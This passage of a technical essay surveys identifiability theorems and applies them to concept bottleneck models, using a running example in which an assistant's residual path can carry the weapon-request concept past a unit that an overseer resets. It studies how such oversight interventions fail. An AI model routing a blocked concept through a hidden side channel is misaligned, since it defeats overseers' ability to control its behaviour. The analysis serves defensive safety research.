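With r = (v + c)/2, the residual is below 0.5 when c = 0 and at or above 0.5 when c = 1, so a threshold at 0.5 is enough to recover c, and I(r; c) is 1 bit. If the overseer resets the concept unit to ĉ = 0 when r = 0.65, a final layer that follows the formula in the table computes a technical level of 1.3, which no input has ever had. But the final layer could instead read c from the threshold and v from 2r mod 1, ignoring the concept unit. The reset would then change nothing, and the assistant would go on helping with the weapon. Training never pairs ĉ = 0 with r = 0.65, so neither loss affects which of these final layers the model learns.

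With r = (v + c/2) mod 1, the residual is uniform on [0, 1) whether c is 0 or 1, because adding a half and wrapping round only shifts the values. So r is independent of c, and also of ĉ, which equals c. The residual therefore meets the independence condition, and no information about c bypasses the unit. But an overseer who resets the unit to turn off c alone also changes the recovered technical level from 0.3 to 0.8, which turns a plain reply into a highly technical one.

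This residual is safe only while v stays out of the concept layer. If another unit outputs v, the final layer can compute the difference between v and r, again mod 1. That difference is 0 for harmless requests and 0.5 for weapon requests, which is the split from the previous section in another form.

Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, and a residual can be independent of c without jumping as the third one does, from just under 1 to 0 as v passes 0.5 in weapon requests. For example, let r be v when c = 0 and 1 − v when c = 1. This residual is also independent of c but has no jump in v, and a reset changes v from 0.3 to 0.7. The third residual uses a shift of one half, but any shift t gives a residual (v + tc) mod 1 that is independent of c, so even with perfect labels there are infinitely many independent residuals to choose from.

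### Independence recovers the rest only together with the concept

A theorem in *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (Shaham, Katz and colleagues, 2021) covers almost exactly this situation. The theorem assumes that the input is an invertible function of two independent factors, one observed and one hidden. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the code and the observed factor. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the observed factor, then the code and the observed factor together determine the hidden factor.

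In the proof, the input contains as much information as the two real factors together, and also as much as the code and the observed factor together. The variables within each pair are independent, so subtracting the observed factor's information from both totals leaves the code with exactly as much information as the hidden factor.

Shaham and colleagues interpret this as recovering the hidden factor "up to entropy-preserving transformation", meaning one that keeps the amount of information the same. But the transformation can differ for each value of the observed factor. The third residual satisfies the theorem, yet r = 0.3 on its own could mean v = 0.3 if the request is harmless or v = 0.8 if it isn't.

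One of their experiments illustrates this with an earlier paper's footage of two toy figures, Bulldog and Bunny, rotating at different speeds. One camera recorded both, and a second recorded only Bulldog. The second camera's picture served as the observed factor, and the aim was to recover Bunny's angle and generate new pictures with Bulldog turned. A code equal to the sum of the two angles would be independent of Bulldog's angle and satisfy the theorem, but with that code, replacing Bulldog's picture would turn Bunny too.

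If v and c are correlated, an independent residual can't avoid side effects. Suppose weapon requests typically call for forty chemical terms and harmless requests for two. Darmois's percentile, which ranks how much chemistry a request calls for against others of its kind, is an independent residual. When the overseer resets the weapon unit, a weapon request at the 50th percentile drops from forty terms to two. A residual that stored the number of terms would keep the chemistry fixed, but it would not be independent of c. The overseer has to choose between these properties, and independence matters more for preventing a bypass.

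### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often conflated. It considers a generator g that produces data from a set of units, and a perfect measuring device e that reads the true factors off the data. In its example, the generator produces coloured shapes and has one unit for size. The unit is *consistent* with size if holding it fixed keeps the shape's size fixed, whatever the other units do. It is *restricted* to size if changing only that unit changes only the size.

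Written for a concept unit ĉ and a residual r, the definitions are

consistency: E ‖ e_c(g(ĉ, r)) − e_c(g(ĉ, r′)) ‖² = 0

restrictiveness: E ‖ e_v(g(ĉ, r)) − e_v(g(ĉ′, r)) ‖² = 0

where E is an average, e_c and e_v measure the true c and v, and the prime marks a second draw. The first line draws r twice for the same ĉ. The second draws ĉ twice for the same r. Shu and colleagues use the word "disentangled" only for a unit with both properties. Neither implies the other.

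Their Theorem 1 shows that if a model reproduces the joint distribution of data and labels, the unit is consistent with its concept. In real data, the measuring device's output always matches the label. The generated data have the same distribution, with the unit's value in place of the label, so the device's output must always match the unit's value in the generated data.

Theorem 2 shows that labels do not guarantee restrictiveness, and the proof is a counterexample much like the third residual. The labelled factor is an angle, the other two factors are the coordinates of a random point in a disc, and the data are all three numbers. A second generator rotates the point by the labelled angle before outputting the data. A uniformly filled disc looks the same after any rotation, so the two generators produce the same data with the same labels. But in the second generator, changing the angle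 from 0 to 90 degrees also moves the point from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The rotation is smooth, so requiring continuity doesn't rule it out.

By the same definitions, consistency of the labelled unit means that the residual is restricted to the other factors. Labels therefore guarantee that changing the residual won't alter the concept, but they don't prevent changes to the concept unit from altering the other factors.

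Even that guarantee depends on Shu and colleagues' assumption that the units can vary separately, so that one can get from any combination of values to any other by changing one group at a time. The second residual, r = (v + c)/2, violates this assumption, because fixing r at 0.65 leaves ĉ = 1 as the only possibility. The formula for restrictiveness then gives zero only because there is no second value to compare. Reversing the definitions so that they start from the real factors does reveal the problem. Holding v at 0.3 and changing c moves the second residual from 0.15 to 0.65 and the third from 0.30 to 0.80, while the clean residual stays at 0.30.

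Concept models are also less constrained than the generators in these theorems, because most of them train on labels and outputs and don't have to reproduce the whole input. The residual can therefore drop, keep or scramble any part of v that the task doesn't need.

High concept accuracy is evidence about the concept units, but not about the residual. All three models in the table have perfect concept scores and the same task accuracy, so these measures can't help someone choose between them.

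When the concept unit makes mistakes, the residuals no longer tie on task loss. Suppose ĉ is wrong on one input in ten, at random, and the right output depends on c. With the first or third residual, the final layer cannot detect the errors, so at least one output in ten will be wrong. With the second, it can read c from the threshold and always be right. The task loss then favours the second residual, which is the one to avoid because it carries the concept. This case is more realistic because few real concept units are perfect. An assistant whose weapon unit misses fictional requests is one example.

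### What training may settle by itself

These theorems show that the data leave open whether a bypass occurs, not that one has to occur. The outcome then depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the optimisation method, which make some solutions easier to reach than others. These preferences are called inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't make the task hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen bias can exploit.

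Evidence suggests that these biases often help. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Each model's supervision targeted either consistency or restrictiveness for a single factor, such as the colour of the wall. The two properties were strongly correlated, although neither implies the other. Because the supervision doesn't guarantee this correlation, Shu and colleagues attribute it to the models' biases. They suggest that it led many researchers to believe that labels on a factor were enough to disentangle it. They left open why the correlation is so strong.

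The correlation has exceptions. In one of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, Shu and colleagues found a unit that set an object's colour consistently but also changed other features, including the type of object. No one could have detected this fault from colour labels alone.

Inductive biases proved unreliable at separating factors without any labels. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, with six settings for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels for the true factors, they found no way to tell which models had separated those factors well. A developer faces the same difficulty with a residual, because the residual is meant to hold what nobody has labelled.

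In the three-residual example, plausible biases favour different residuals. If noise shifts r by up to 0.01, the first and third residuals give v to within 0.01, but the second gives it only to within 0.02 because the final layer has to double r. Noise in the residual therefore favours keeping the concept out of it, while errors in the concept unit favour carrying the concept in the residual. Simplicity bias, a preference for simple functions, may favour r = v over the shifted version, but it could equally favour reading c from wherever it is easiest to use. Debot and Marra's digit-addition models relied heavily on a side channel they didn't need.

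A guarantee therefore needs something beyond concept labels and task accuracy. Several theorems restore identifiability by adding observations or limiting the mixing function. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) bring many of the theorems that add observations into one framework. They ask which transformations of the hidden factors remain possible when the data come from several known conditions. For the three residuals, the added observations would have to distinguish a change in c alone from a change in both c and v.

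## Extra supervision that can separate the residual from the concepts

The three residuals for the weapon concept fitted the training data equally well partly because all the requests came from one population. Requests from a second population can distinguish between them. Suppose a developer collects requests from a general help site, where the technical level v is uniform between 0 and 1 as before, and from a forum for engineers, where v has density 2v, so higher levels are more common. On both sites, v is independent of the weapon concept c.

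The clean residual, r = v, is also independent of c on the forum. The shifted residual, r = (v + c/2) mod 1, depends on c there, falling below 0.5 for 25% of harmless requests and 75% of weapon requests. A developer who requires r to be independent of c on each site separately will therefore reject the shifted residual.

With these two sites, the residual must be v itself, up to relabelling. Let r equal v for harmless requests and φ(v) for weapon requests, where φ is any invertible function. Independence on both sites requires φ to leave the distribution of v unchanged on each site. φ then preserves the ratio of the two densities. That ratio is 2v at level v, so 2φ(v) = 2v and φ(v) = v.

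However, only some differences between the two sites help. If technical levels on the forum clustered symmetrically around 0.5, a residual equal to v for harmless requests and 1 − v for weapon requests would be independent of c on both sites, but resetting the unit would still change the technical level.

### An observed variable that shifts the factors

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* develops this idea for any number of hidden factors. The site is an auxiliary variable u, which the developer records with each input and which shifts the distribution of the factors. Other choices for u include the time of a recording, a pixel's position in an image and a class label. The factors z₁, …, zₙ need not be independent overall, only once u is known. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) writes this as

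log p(z | u) = Σ_i q_i(z_i, u)

Contrastive learning is one way to use u. A classifier learns to distinguish inputs paired with their own u from inputs paired with a randomly drawn one. An ideal classifier's score is log p(x | u) − log p(x). Subtracting the scores for two values of u cancels everything that doesn't depend on u, including the distortion from the unknown mixing function, and leaves a sum with one term per factor.

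Yi and colleagues call this difference, log p(z | u) − log p(z | u₀), an attribute potential. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models produce the same data for every observed u, some invertible map turns the factors of one into those of the other and preserves all the attribute potentials. In the two-site example, the step from the ratio of densities to φ(v) = v used the same argument.

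With several factors, a map that blends them generally creates terms that depend on two factors at once, and the potentials contain no such terms. Ruling out such a map for n factors means solving for 2n unknowns, because the slope and curvature of each factor's log density enter separately. Each value of u after the first supplies one equation, so 2n + 1 sufficiently different values determine the factors up to order and a rescaling of each.

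*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies the idea to variational autoencoders, networks that encode an input as hidden variables and reconstruct it from them. Ordinary variational autoencoders are generally not identifiable, but letting the distribution of the hidden variables depend on u fixes this. Developers can then train the model by approximate maximum likelihood instead of through a classifier. The method also allows for noise and for fewer hidden variables than measurements.

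If a residual path met these conditions and s was one of the factors, a single number would contain all the information about s. A developer could find that number with a few labels and remove it. But chemistry and weapon requests are correlated even among the users of a single site, so u would have to record whatever explains the correlation. A residual with 500 factors would also need 1,001 sites.

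Yi and colleagues show that, in one family of models, having too few conditions still lets the data determine the factors along the directions in which the conditions differ, up to a linear map and a shift. Any distortion in the remaining directions goes undetected. Two models can also match on every site the developer has sampled and differ on a new one, unless a further assumption ties the new site to the old ones.

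### Pairs that share some factors

With paired examples, the hidden factors do not have to be independent. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), every example comes in two versions. Some hidden factors, called content, are the same in both, while the others, called style, may change. With photographs, researchers usually make the second version by cropping or recolouring the first.

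The aim is to recover the shared factors as a group. Let b be the true shared factors and b̂ the learned representation. The representation block-identifies b if b̂ = h(b) for some invertible function h. Because h is invertible, b̂ keeps all the information in b. It adds nothing from the changing factors, since h depends only on b. However, h may still mix the shared factors with one another.

The main theorem assumes that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, that every combination of factor values can occur, and that the developer knows how many shared factors there are. Each changing factor must sometimes change, and must be able to move to any nearby value when it does. The shared factors may influence the changing ones. Training then looks for an encoder g that minimises

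E ‖ g(x) − g(x′) ‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are the two versions. The first term penalises any difference between their representations. The second rewards entropy, meaning outputs spread evenly over the available range, because otherwise an encoder could score perfectly by giving the same output for everything.

The proof is by contradiction. The true shared factors, rescaled to be uniform, reach the lowest possible loss because they agree within every pair and have maximum entropy. Any other solution with the lowest loss must therefore have both properties. If its output depended on a changing factor anywhere, some pairs that differ in that factor would get different outputs. Maximum entropy then ensures that the representation keeps all the information about the shared factors.

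For a concept layer, the useful pairs differ in c and share everything else. The second residual and the shifted residual each change by 0.5 within such a pair, and the first term penalises that change. Only the clean residual avoids the penalty, and it would do so even if v and c were correlated.

A residual that passes can still help to predict c. In the earlier example of chemical terms, training on pairs that hold the number of terms fixed leads to a residual that stores this number, which is a strong clue to c. Requiring independence leads to a residual that stores the percentile instead. The two kinds of training therefore favor different residuals whenever c and v are correlated. They can agree if another unit in the concept layer already shows the number of terms, because r only has to be independent of s and ŝ given the other units.

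*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to pairs of different types of data, such as an image and its caption, where each type can have its own mixing function and private factors. Both groups of researchers tested their theorems on simulated data by predicting the true factors from the learned representation. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the factors that these predictions explain.

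| Simulated data | Shared factors (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Changing factors | Shared factors (Daunhawer and colleagues) | Changing factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors independent, each changing factor always changes | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| The same, but each changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Factors also correlated within each group | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
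| Shared factors also influence changing ones | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The high scores for changing factors in the last row are compatible with the theorem, because a perfect record of the shared factors would predict much of what they influence. The third row is more worrying because the two groups of factors are independent there, so a score of 0.56 means that the representation itself contains information about the changing factors. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that correlated shared factors take up less of the representation's capacity. The entropy reward then encourages the encoder to fill the remaining capacity.

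They saw the same effect with computer-generated images and captions. The image and caption in each pair matched in an object's shape and position but could differ in its colour. When the representation was larger than necessary to encode the shared factors, it also encoded colour. A residual path in a language model may have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows how many factors it should encode.

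Each caption also used one of five phrasings, which had no counterpart in the image. A classifier could still recover the phrasing from the caption's representation with 48% to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors. Whether a request seeks help with a weapon is also discrete, so the theorem doesn't cover it either.

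### Several domains without pairs

Data from several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, are easier to collect than pairs. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some factors have the same distribution in every domain, that the others vary, and that all factors are independent of one another within each domain. With n_s varying factors and 2n_s + 1 sufficiently different domains, the data determine each varying factor individually. If 4 of 64 factors vary, that takes 9 domains, compared with 129 if all 64 vary.

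A second theorem block-identifies the invariant factors. It requires the domains to differ enough that no combination of varying factors looks invariant by accident. For every set of factor values whose definition involves the varying factors, such as "technical level above 0.5", at least two domains must give the set different probabilities. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) points out that different sets can rely on different pairs of domains.

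The proof relies mainly on this condition. A learned invariant factor has the same distribution in every domain. If it depended on a varying factor, the event that it falls in some range would define a set that the condition forbids, with the same probability in every domain.

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) reduces the number of domains required to as few as two, if the group of invariant factors is independent of the group of varying factors. That would suit a developer with only a couple of data sources, but if s is among the varying factors, the independence assumption rules out any connection between weapon requests and the rest of the prompt.

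Kong and colleagues simulated data with two invariant and two varying factors, for which their first theorem requires five domains. The average correlation between the learned and true varying factors was 0.67 with three domains, 0.80 with five and 0.91 with nine. The R² for the invariant factors was 0.59, 0.74 and 0.85, respectively. Meeting the minimum number of domains was therefore not enough to bring the scores close to 1.

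They also tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Its average accuracy at recognising objects in a domain without labels was 93.5%, against 91.3% for the best earlier method. But the model had four varying factors, for which the theorem requires nine domains, and PACS has four. The accuracy is a good practical result but weak evidence that the model separated the factors.

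For the assistant, the domains could be websites with different rates of weapon requests. Ideally the sites would differ only in that rate, but a site for novelists and a site for chemistry homework also differ in topic, tone and vocabulary. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (Yan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in reviews. A happy customer calls food "tasty" and a film "thrilling", so the words that express a sentiment depend on the subject. That dependence can vary from one domain to another, and the distribution of subjects varies as well. The paper therefore drops the invariance and independence assumptions and relies instead on the structure of the mixing function.

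Even a perfect separation wouldn't stop a model from using s. In *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier that has to distinguish cows, which usually stand on grass, from camels, which usually stand in deserts. Assuming conditions under which the animal and the background can be separated from the data, they prove that a predictor with access to both has a lower expected loss than one that sees only the animal, as long as the background adds information about the label. Li and colleagues want to use this to improve accuracy, but it should concern an overseer. A developer who has located s in the residual still has to remove it, because a model trained for accuracy gains by using s wherever s is available.

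### Changing one factor at a time

The websites differ in many ways at once, whereas an intervention on the data changes how one factor arises and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. (A concept intervention changes a unit inside the model.) Yi and colleagues show that the attribute potential then contains terms only for the factors that the intervention targets. Many theorems in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from data, depend on this property.

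For example, suppose a developer raises the share of weapon requests in a dataset from 50% to 80% and changes nothing else. Each weapon request becomes 1.6 times as common, and each harmless request 0.4 times as common. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart would learn these ratios, which would reveal s for every prompt without any labels for s.

However, changing how often c occurs determines the concept unit but not the residual. The distribution of technical level is unchanged within weapon requests and within harmless ones, so any residual that was independent of c in the first dataset, including the shifted one, is also independent of it in the second. To determine the residual, the developer needs data in which v changes, as on the engineers' forum, or pairs in which v stays the same while c changes.

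Interventions on different factors can also extend a guarantee to conditions outside the data. Suppose two models agree on a dataset with extra weapon requests and on another with extra fiction. If neither intervention affects the process behind the other factor, the attribute potentials add. Yi and colleagues prove that the models must then also agree on data with more of both. This matters to an overseer because the combination may be rare in training.

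### Writing counterfactual pairs for text

A counterfactual pair consists of a prompt and the same prompt as it would have been if only s had been different. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues can be interpreted in terms of such pairs, since they treat the second version of an image as what the image would have been if only its style had changed.

In the running example, an annotator could start with a prompt about a story in which a character builds a bomb in a shed. In the original, the user asks which parts the character needs and how they fit together. The annotator rewrites the prompt so that the user asks what investigators would find in the shed afterwards, but keeps the scene, length and technical tone the same. The developer then trains r to be the same for both prompts, and the weapon unit to be 1 for the original and 0 for the rewrite.

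The rewriting can fail in several ways. For example, if the harmless versions are always shorter, r must lose information about length, which makes the replies worse but doesn't create a bypass. The weapon unit may also learn to respond to length.

A rewrite that leaves the purpose unchanged is more dangerous. An annotator may replace "bomb" with "device" and mark the prompt as harmless, although it still asks for the same instructions. The original and the rewrite then share s, so the training objective rewards keeping s in r. Occasional failures do limited damage, because the successful pairs still penalise any trace of s in r. But if annotators fail on every fictional prompt, r can carry the user's purpose on those prompts without penalty. The mislabelled fiction in the earlier example left the same gap.

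Sometimes no rewrite exists because the text doesn't determine s. For example, a chemistry teacher and a bomb-maker might send identical prompts. The assumption of an invertible mixing function then fails, and no amount of supervision on prompts can recover s.

Purpose also affects other features of a prompt, such as how much detail it asks for. Someone who wants a working device will ask for more detail than a novelist. The theorem allows the shared factors to influence the changing ones, but not the reverse. If annotators let the level of detail change along with the purpose, detail becomes a changing factor and r loses it. If they hold it fixed, r can keep it, but the pairs include prompts that few real users would write. The developer has to decide whether r should keep the level of detail.

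Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be hard to design image edits that leave particular factors unchanged. A classifier could identify the type of object perfectly from the learned representation when they changed the colours in a three-dimensional scene before rendering it, but its score fell to 0.42 when they distorted the colours of the finished image instead. Rewriting a prompt may pose the same difficulty, because it also edits the finished product. Yan and colleagues add that collecting paired text is laborious and sometimes infeasible.

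### What labels determine in concept models

Two papers prove results for concept models themselves. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when training yields both the right concepts and the right inference layer, the paper's term for the label predictor f. A model that fits the training data perfectly but gets at least one of them wrong has learned a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

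In one example, the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. In the training pairs, the digits are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model could record only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtract the second value from the first. This is right for every training pair but fails when an even digit comes before an odd one.

The identifiability theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the task label, and that the inference layer cannot become more confident when probability is spread over several concept values. Under these assumptions, it is enough to check deterministic models, in which each combination of true concepts leads to one combination of learned concepts, and each combination of learned concepts leads to one answer. If the only deterministic models that fit the training data are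 the intended one and its harmless relabellings, every model with the best possible fit has the right concepts and the right inference layer.

Few tasks pass this check without concept labels. With digits from 0 to 4, there are exactly 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule for odd sums, and about 100,000 if it has to learn the rule too. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck without concept labels on two tasks involving digits. When the task was to give the sum, which provably admits no shortcuts, the concepts had an F1 score of 0.99 (1 is perfect). When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the concepts scored 0.09, though the answers still scored 0.90.

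Full concept labels guarantee the right concepts but don't determine how the inference layer uses them. With these labels and the restricted training pairs, the model's answers scored 0.97 on familiar kinds of pairs but 0.40 on an unfamiliar kind, an even digit followed by an odd one. Also training the inference layer directly on true concepts and their answers raised the second score to 0.97. An overseer who resets a unit similarly creates unfamiliar combinations, such as ĉ = 0 with r = 0.65.

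The second assumption also makes the concept set complete, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that needs a residual to do its task. Bortolotti and colleagues' models have no residual, so they don't need to consider what else one might carry.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, reverse the usual order of training. They first learn all the hidden factors from data without concept labels, using methods like those above, and then use labels to find out which factor corresponds to which concept. A regression predicts each concept from the learned factors, with a penalty that favours using only one. To estimate the regression to within an error E, it is enough to have

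n ≥ 64c²σ² ( p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ) ) / E²

labelled examples. Here d is the number of factors, δ the accepted chance of failure, σ the noise in the labels and p the number of terms that describe each factor. The constant c, which has nothing to do with concept values, is larger when the assumption allows stronger correlations between the factors.

The required number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 factors to 1,000 raises it by about 79%. Few labels are therefore needed once the factors are separate. This would be an advantage for a residual path, because s would have its own factor even before anyone thought to label it.

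But the theorem assumes that the factors are already separate, which is the hard part. In tests with ten factors, the regression matched every factor correctly from 20 labels when one method had learned the factors, but a fifth of the matches were still wrong with 100 labels when an identifiable variational autoencoder had learned them. For p = 1, the theorem also requires the correlation between any two factors to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Weapon requests and chemistry are surely more correlated than that, although Fokkema and colleagues found that the method often works well beyond this limit.

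### When a few labels are wrong

Wrong labels can let s through even when they are rare and unrelated to s. Suppose half of all prompts are weapon requests and annotators mislabel a random 5% of prompts. The weapon unit learns to match the label exactly, and r is 1 where the label is wrong and 0 elsewhere. The final layer computes the exclusive-or of the unit's output and r, which always equals s.

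| True s | Label and weapon unit | r | Final layer computes | After resetting the unit to 0 | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |

The residual holds very little information:

H(r) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

The residual r is independent of the label, because a label of 0 and a label of 1 are equally likely to be wrong. It is also independent of s. The label alone gives 0.71 bits about s, and the label and r together give the full 1 bit. This is another case of the split, which a developer could detect from I(r; s, ŝ) = 0.29 bits, but only if they know s.

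In the last row of the table, which occurs for one weapon request in twenty, the weapon unit reads 0 while the assistant helps with a weapon. The third row is just as bad for an overseer who intervenes. The request and reply are harmless, but the unit reads 1, and resetting it to 0 makes the final layer treat the request as a weapon request.

If the errors are random, a model can store them only by memorising the training examples. It cannot predict which labels would be wrong on new prompts, and a unit trained on enough data will tend to learn s itself and become more accurate than its labels. The order that Fokkema and colleagues use has a similar benefit, since random errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. The bypass carries over to new prompts when the errors follow a pattern in the text. For instance, annotators might misread prompts in a certain dialect, which make up 5%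 of the total and are as likely to be dangerous as other prompts.

Counterfactual pairs don't catch this fault. Changing the purpose of a prompt doesn't change its dialect, so r is the same for both versions and passes the test. The fault is in the weapon unit, which mixes purpose with dialect and so isn't clean. Correct labels would fix it, and a small number would be enough to detect it. If a developer rechecked 1,000 random prompts, they would find about 50 mislabeled, and r would be 1 on exactly those prompts.

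## Structural assumptions and how far the theorems reach

Pairs of prompts, extra websites and interventions all require collecting special data. Other theorems replace some or all of that data with an assumption about how the hidden factors produce what we observe. Making an assumption takes less effort than collecting data, but the assumption may be false, and with text it is often hard to tell whether it is.

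### Classes that combine concepts differently

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) starts from data sorted into classes, such as photographs sorted by species, with no concept labels. The distribution of some hidden concepts depends on the class, while the others, written z_B, have the same distribution in every class. Given the class, the class-dependent concepts must be independent of one another and of z_B.

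Let M_ij be 1 if class j affects concept i, and 0 otherwise. The main assumption, structural diversity, says that every class-dependent concept i has a set of classes J with one member j such that

M_ij = 1, and M_ik = 0 for every other class k in J,

while each of the other concepts has a 1 somewhere in those other classes. In other words, some classes must lack concept i but between them use all the rest.

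For example, suppose an assistant's training prompts come from four sections of a forum:

| Concept | Homework | Stories | Explosives | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fiction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three concepts meet the condition. Without the firearms section, chemistry would fail it, because every section with danger would also have chemistry.

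Training penalises the number of links between classes and learned concepts. This keeps chemistry out of the learned danger factor, because a danger factor that contained some chemistry would need an extra link to the homework section. But without the firearms section, a learned chemistry factor could also contain danger without needing extra links. Zheng and colleagues prove a guarantee for pairs of classes that has the same asymmetry. Comparing explosives with homework ensures that the learned danger factor is free of chemistry, but not that the learned chemistry factor is free of danger. It is more important to an overseer that the chemistry factor is free of danger, because danger inside it can bypass the weapon unit.

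Some sets of classes can't meet the condition. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that have only overlapping features, such as "barks" and "furry", so comparing breeds can't isolate any single feature.

If the classes also differ enough in distribution, the theorem shows that z_B can be recovered as a block. A residual that holds only z_B would be independent of danger, as an overseer wants, but only because the theorem assumes that z_B is independent of the classes. Such a residual could carry only features that are equally common in homework, stories and weapon threads. Few features of text would qualify, since even sentence length probably differs between them.

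### Factors with orthogonal effects

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, need neither classes nor labels. They assume that each factor changes the data in its own direction. If f is the function that turns factors z into data, then for any two factors

(∂f/∂z_i)ᵀ (∂f/∂z_j) = 0

at every point, so small changes to different factors move the data at right angles to each other.

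This condition is not enough by itself. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball's position on a field. Distance east and distance north meet the condition, but so do distance from a corner and compass bearing, or a pair of diagonal axes. They therefore add a second assumption, that every combination of factor values can occur within a bounded range. On a rectangular field, only the east and north distances meet it, because how far the ball can be from a corner depends on the bearing.

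The proof uses the edges of this box-shaped range. Any map between two valid solutions must take the edges of one box to the edges of the other, and along an edge it can only reorder and rescale the factors. This extends to the interior under a further condition, roughly that changing several factors together reveals no interaction that changing them one at a time would miss.

The factors may be strongly correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible. Altitude and temperature qualify because someone can heat a room on a mountain. Purpose and detail would fail this condition if, for example, weapon requests in the training data never came with a very low level of detail. The shape of the range also determines which factors the theorem recovers. On a field shaped like half a ring, every distance from the centre can occur with every bearing, but some combinations of east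 and north positions fall outside the field. The theorem would therefore recover distance and bearing instead of east and north, even though the ball moves in the same way as on a rectangular field.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. All fitted the data about equally well, but the unconstrained models consistently failed to recover the factors. Models with an orthogonality penalty often came close to perfect recovery, whether the factors were independent or dependent. The team also tested variational autoencoders, whose standard design implicitly favours orthogonal effects. On pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, replacing the part responsible with a more flexible one lowered a disentanglement score from 0.53 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Orthogonality therefore seems to explain much of these autoencoders' success.

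However, Simon and colleagues treat the orthogonality condition as a definition of a concept, not as a fact to check in each dataset. "Seeks help with a weapon" may not be a concept in this sense, because changing a prompt's purpose and changing its topic both alter its vocabulary. The factors recovered under the theorem might then each blend purpose and topic, and an overseer would have no control over this.

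### Orthogonal groups of factors

A residual only has to be separate from the concepts as a group. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* uses data from several domains, with content factors b that have the same distribution everywhere and style factors w that vary. Write J_b and J_w for the matrices of derivatives of the data with respect to each group. Differential independence means that

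J_bᵀ J_w = 0,

so any small change in content moves the data at right angles to any small change in style. Content and style may still be correlated, as lighting is with the shape of an object. Sufficient differences between the domains recover the content block, and orthogonality is needed only for the style block.

A small example shows what happens when the angle is slightly off. Let the data be two numbers, with content pushing along (1, 0) and style along (sin ξ, cos ξ), so that ξ is the deviation from a right angle. If training enforces a right angle anyway, the learned style becomes

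ŵ = w + b sin ξ.

For a deviation of 10 degrees, the learned style contains 0.17 times the content. The paper proves more generally that the content block is still correct, while the learned style picks up a trace of content. The bound on this trace grows with the deviation and with how strongly content affects the data, and shrinks if the learned style has a strong effect in every direction.

The bound limits how fast ŵ changes with b, not how much information ŵ carries about b. Suppose b and w could each be only 0 or 1. Then ŵ would be 0, 0.17, 1 or 1.17, and a later layer could read b exactly. A small trace of b is harder to read when the factors are continuous, as the theorem assumes, but many facts about a prompt are yes-or-no.

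The choice of residual block therefore matters. If the sites differ in their rate of weapon requests, s is a style factor, and a developer can use the content block as the residual. That block then contains no trace of style, even if the angle is imperfect. If the style block is the residual instead, it may pick up traces of any concept the sites share.

In the paper's experiments with animal photographs, pose is the content and breed is the style. Without the orthogonality term, the generator turned a tiger into a leopard when only the pose should have changed.

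### A residual with room to spare

Most of these theorems assume that the developer knows the number of factors. In practice nobody does, so developers make the residual generously wide, which leaves room for a copy of the concepts.

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* explains how a useless encoder can meet all of the paper's training requirements. The learned content must have the same distribution in every domain, the learned style must be independent of the content, and the two together must preserve all the information in the data. If the style block is large enough, an encoder can output the same constant as the content of every input and copy everything into the style. The constant meets the first two requirements because it has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the style, and the copy in the style meets the third.

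The remedy is to choose, among all the solutions that meet the requirements, the one that minimises

E ‖ŵ‖₀,

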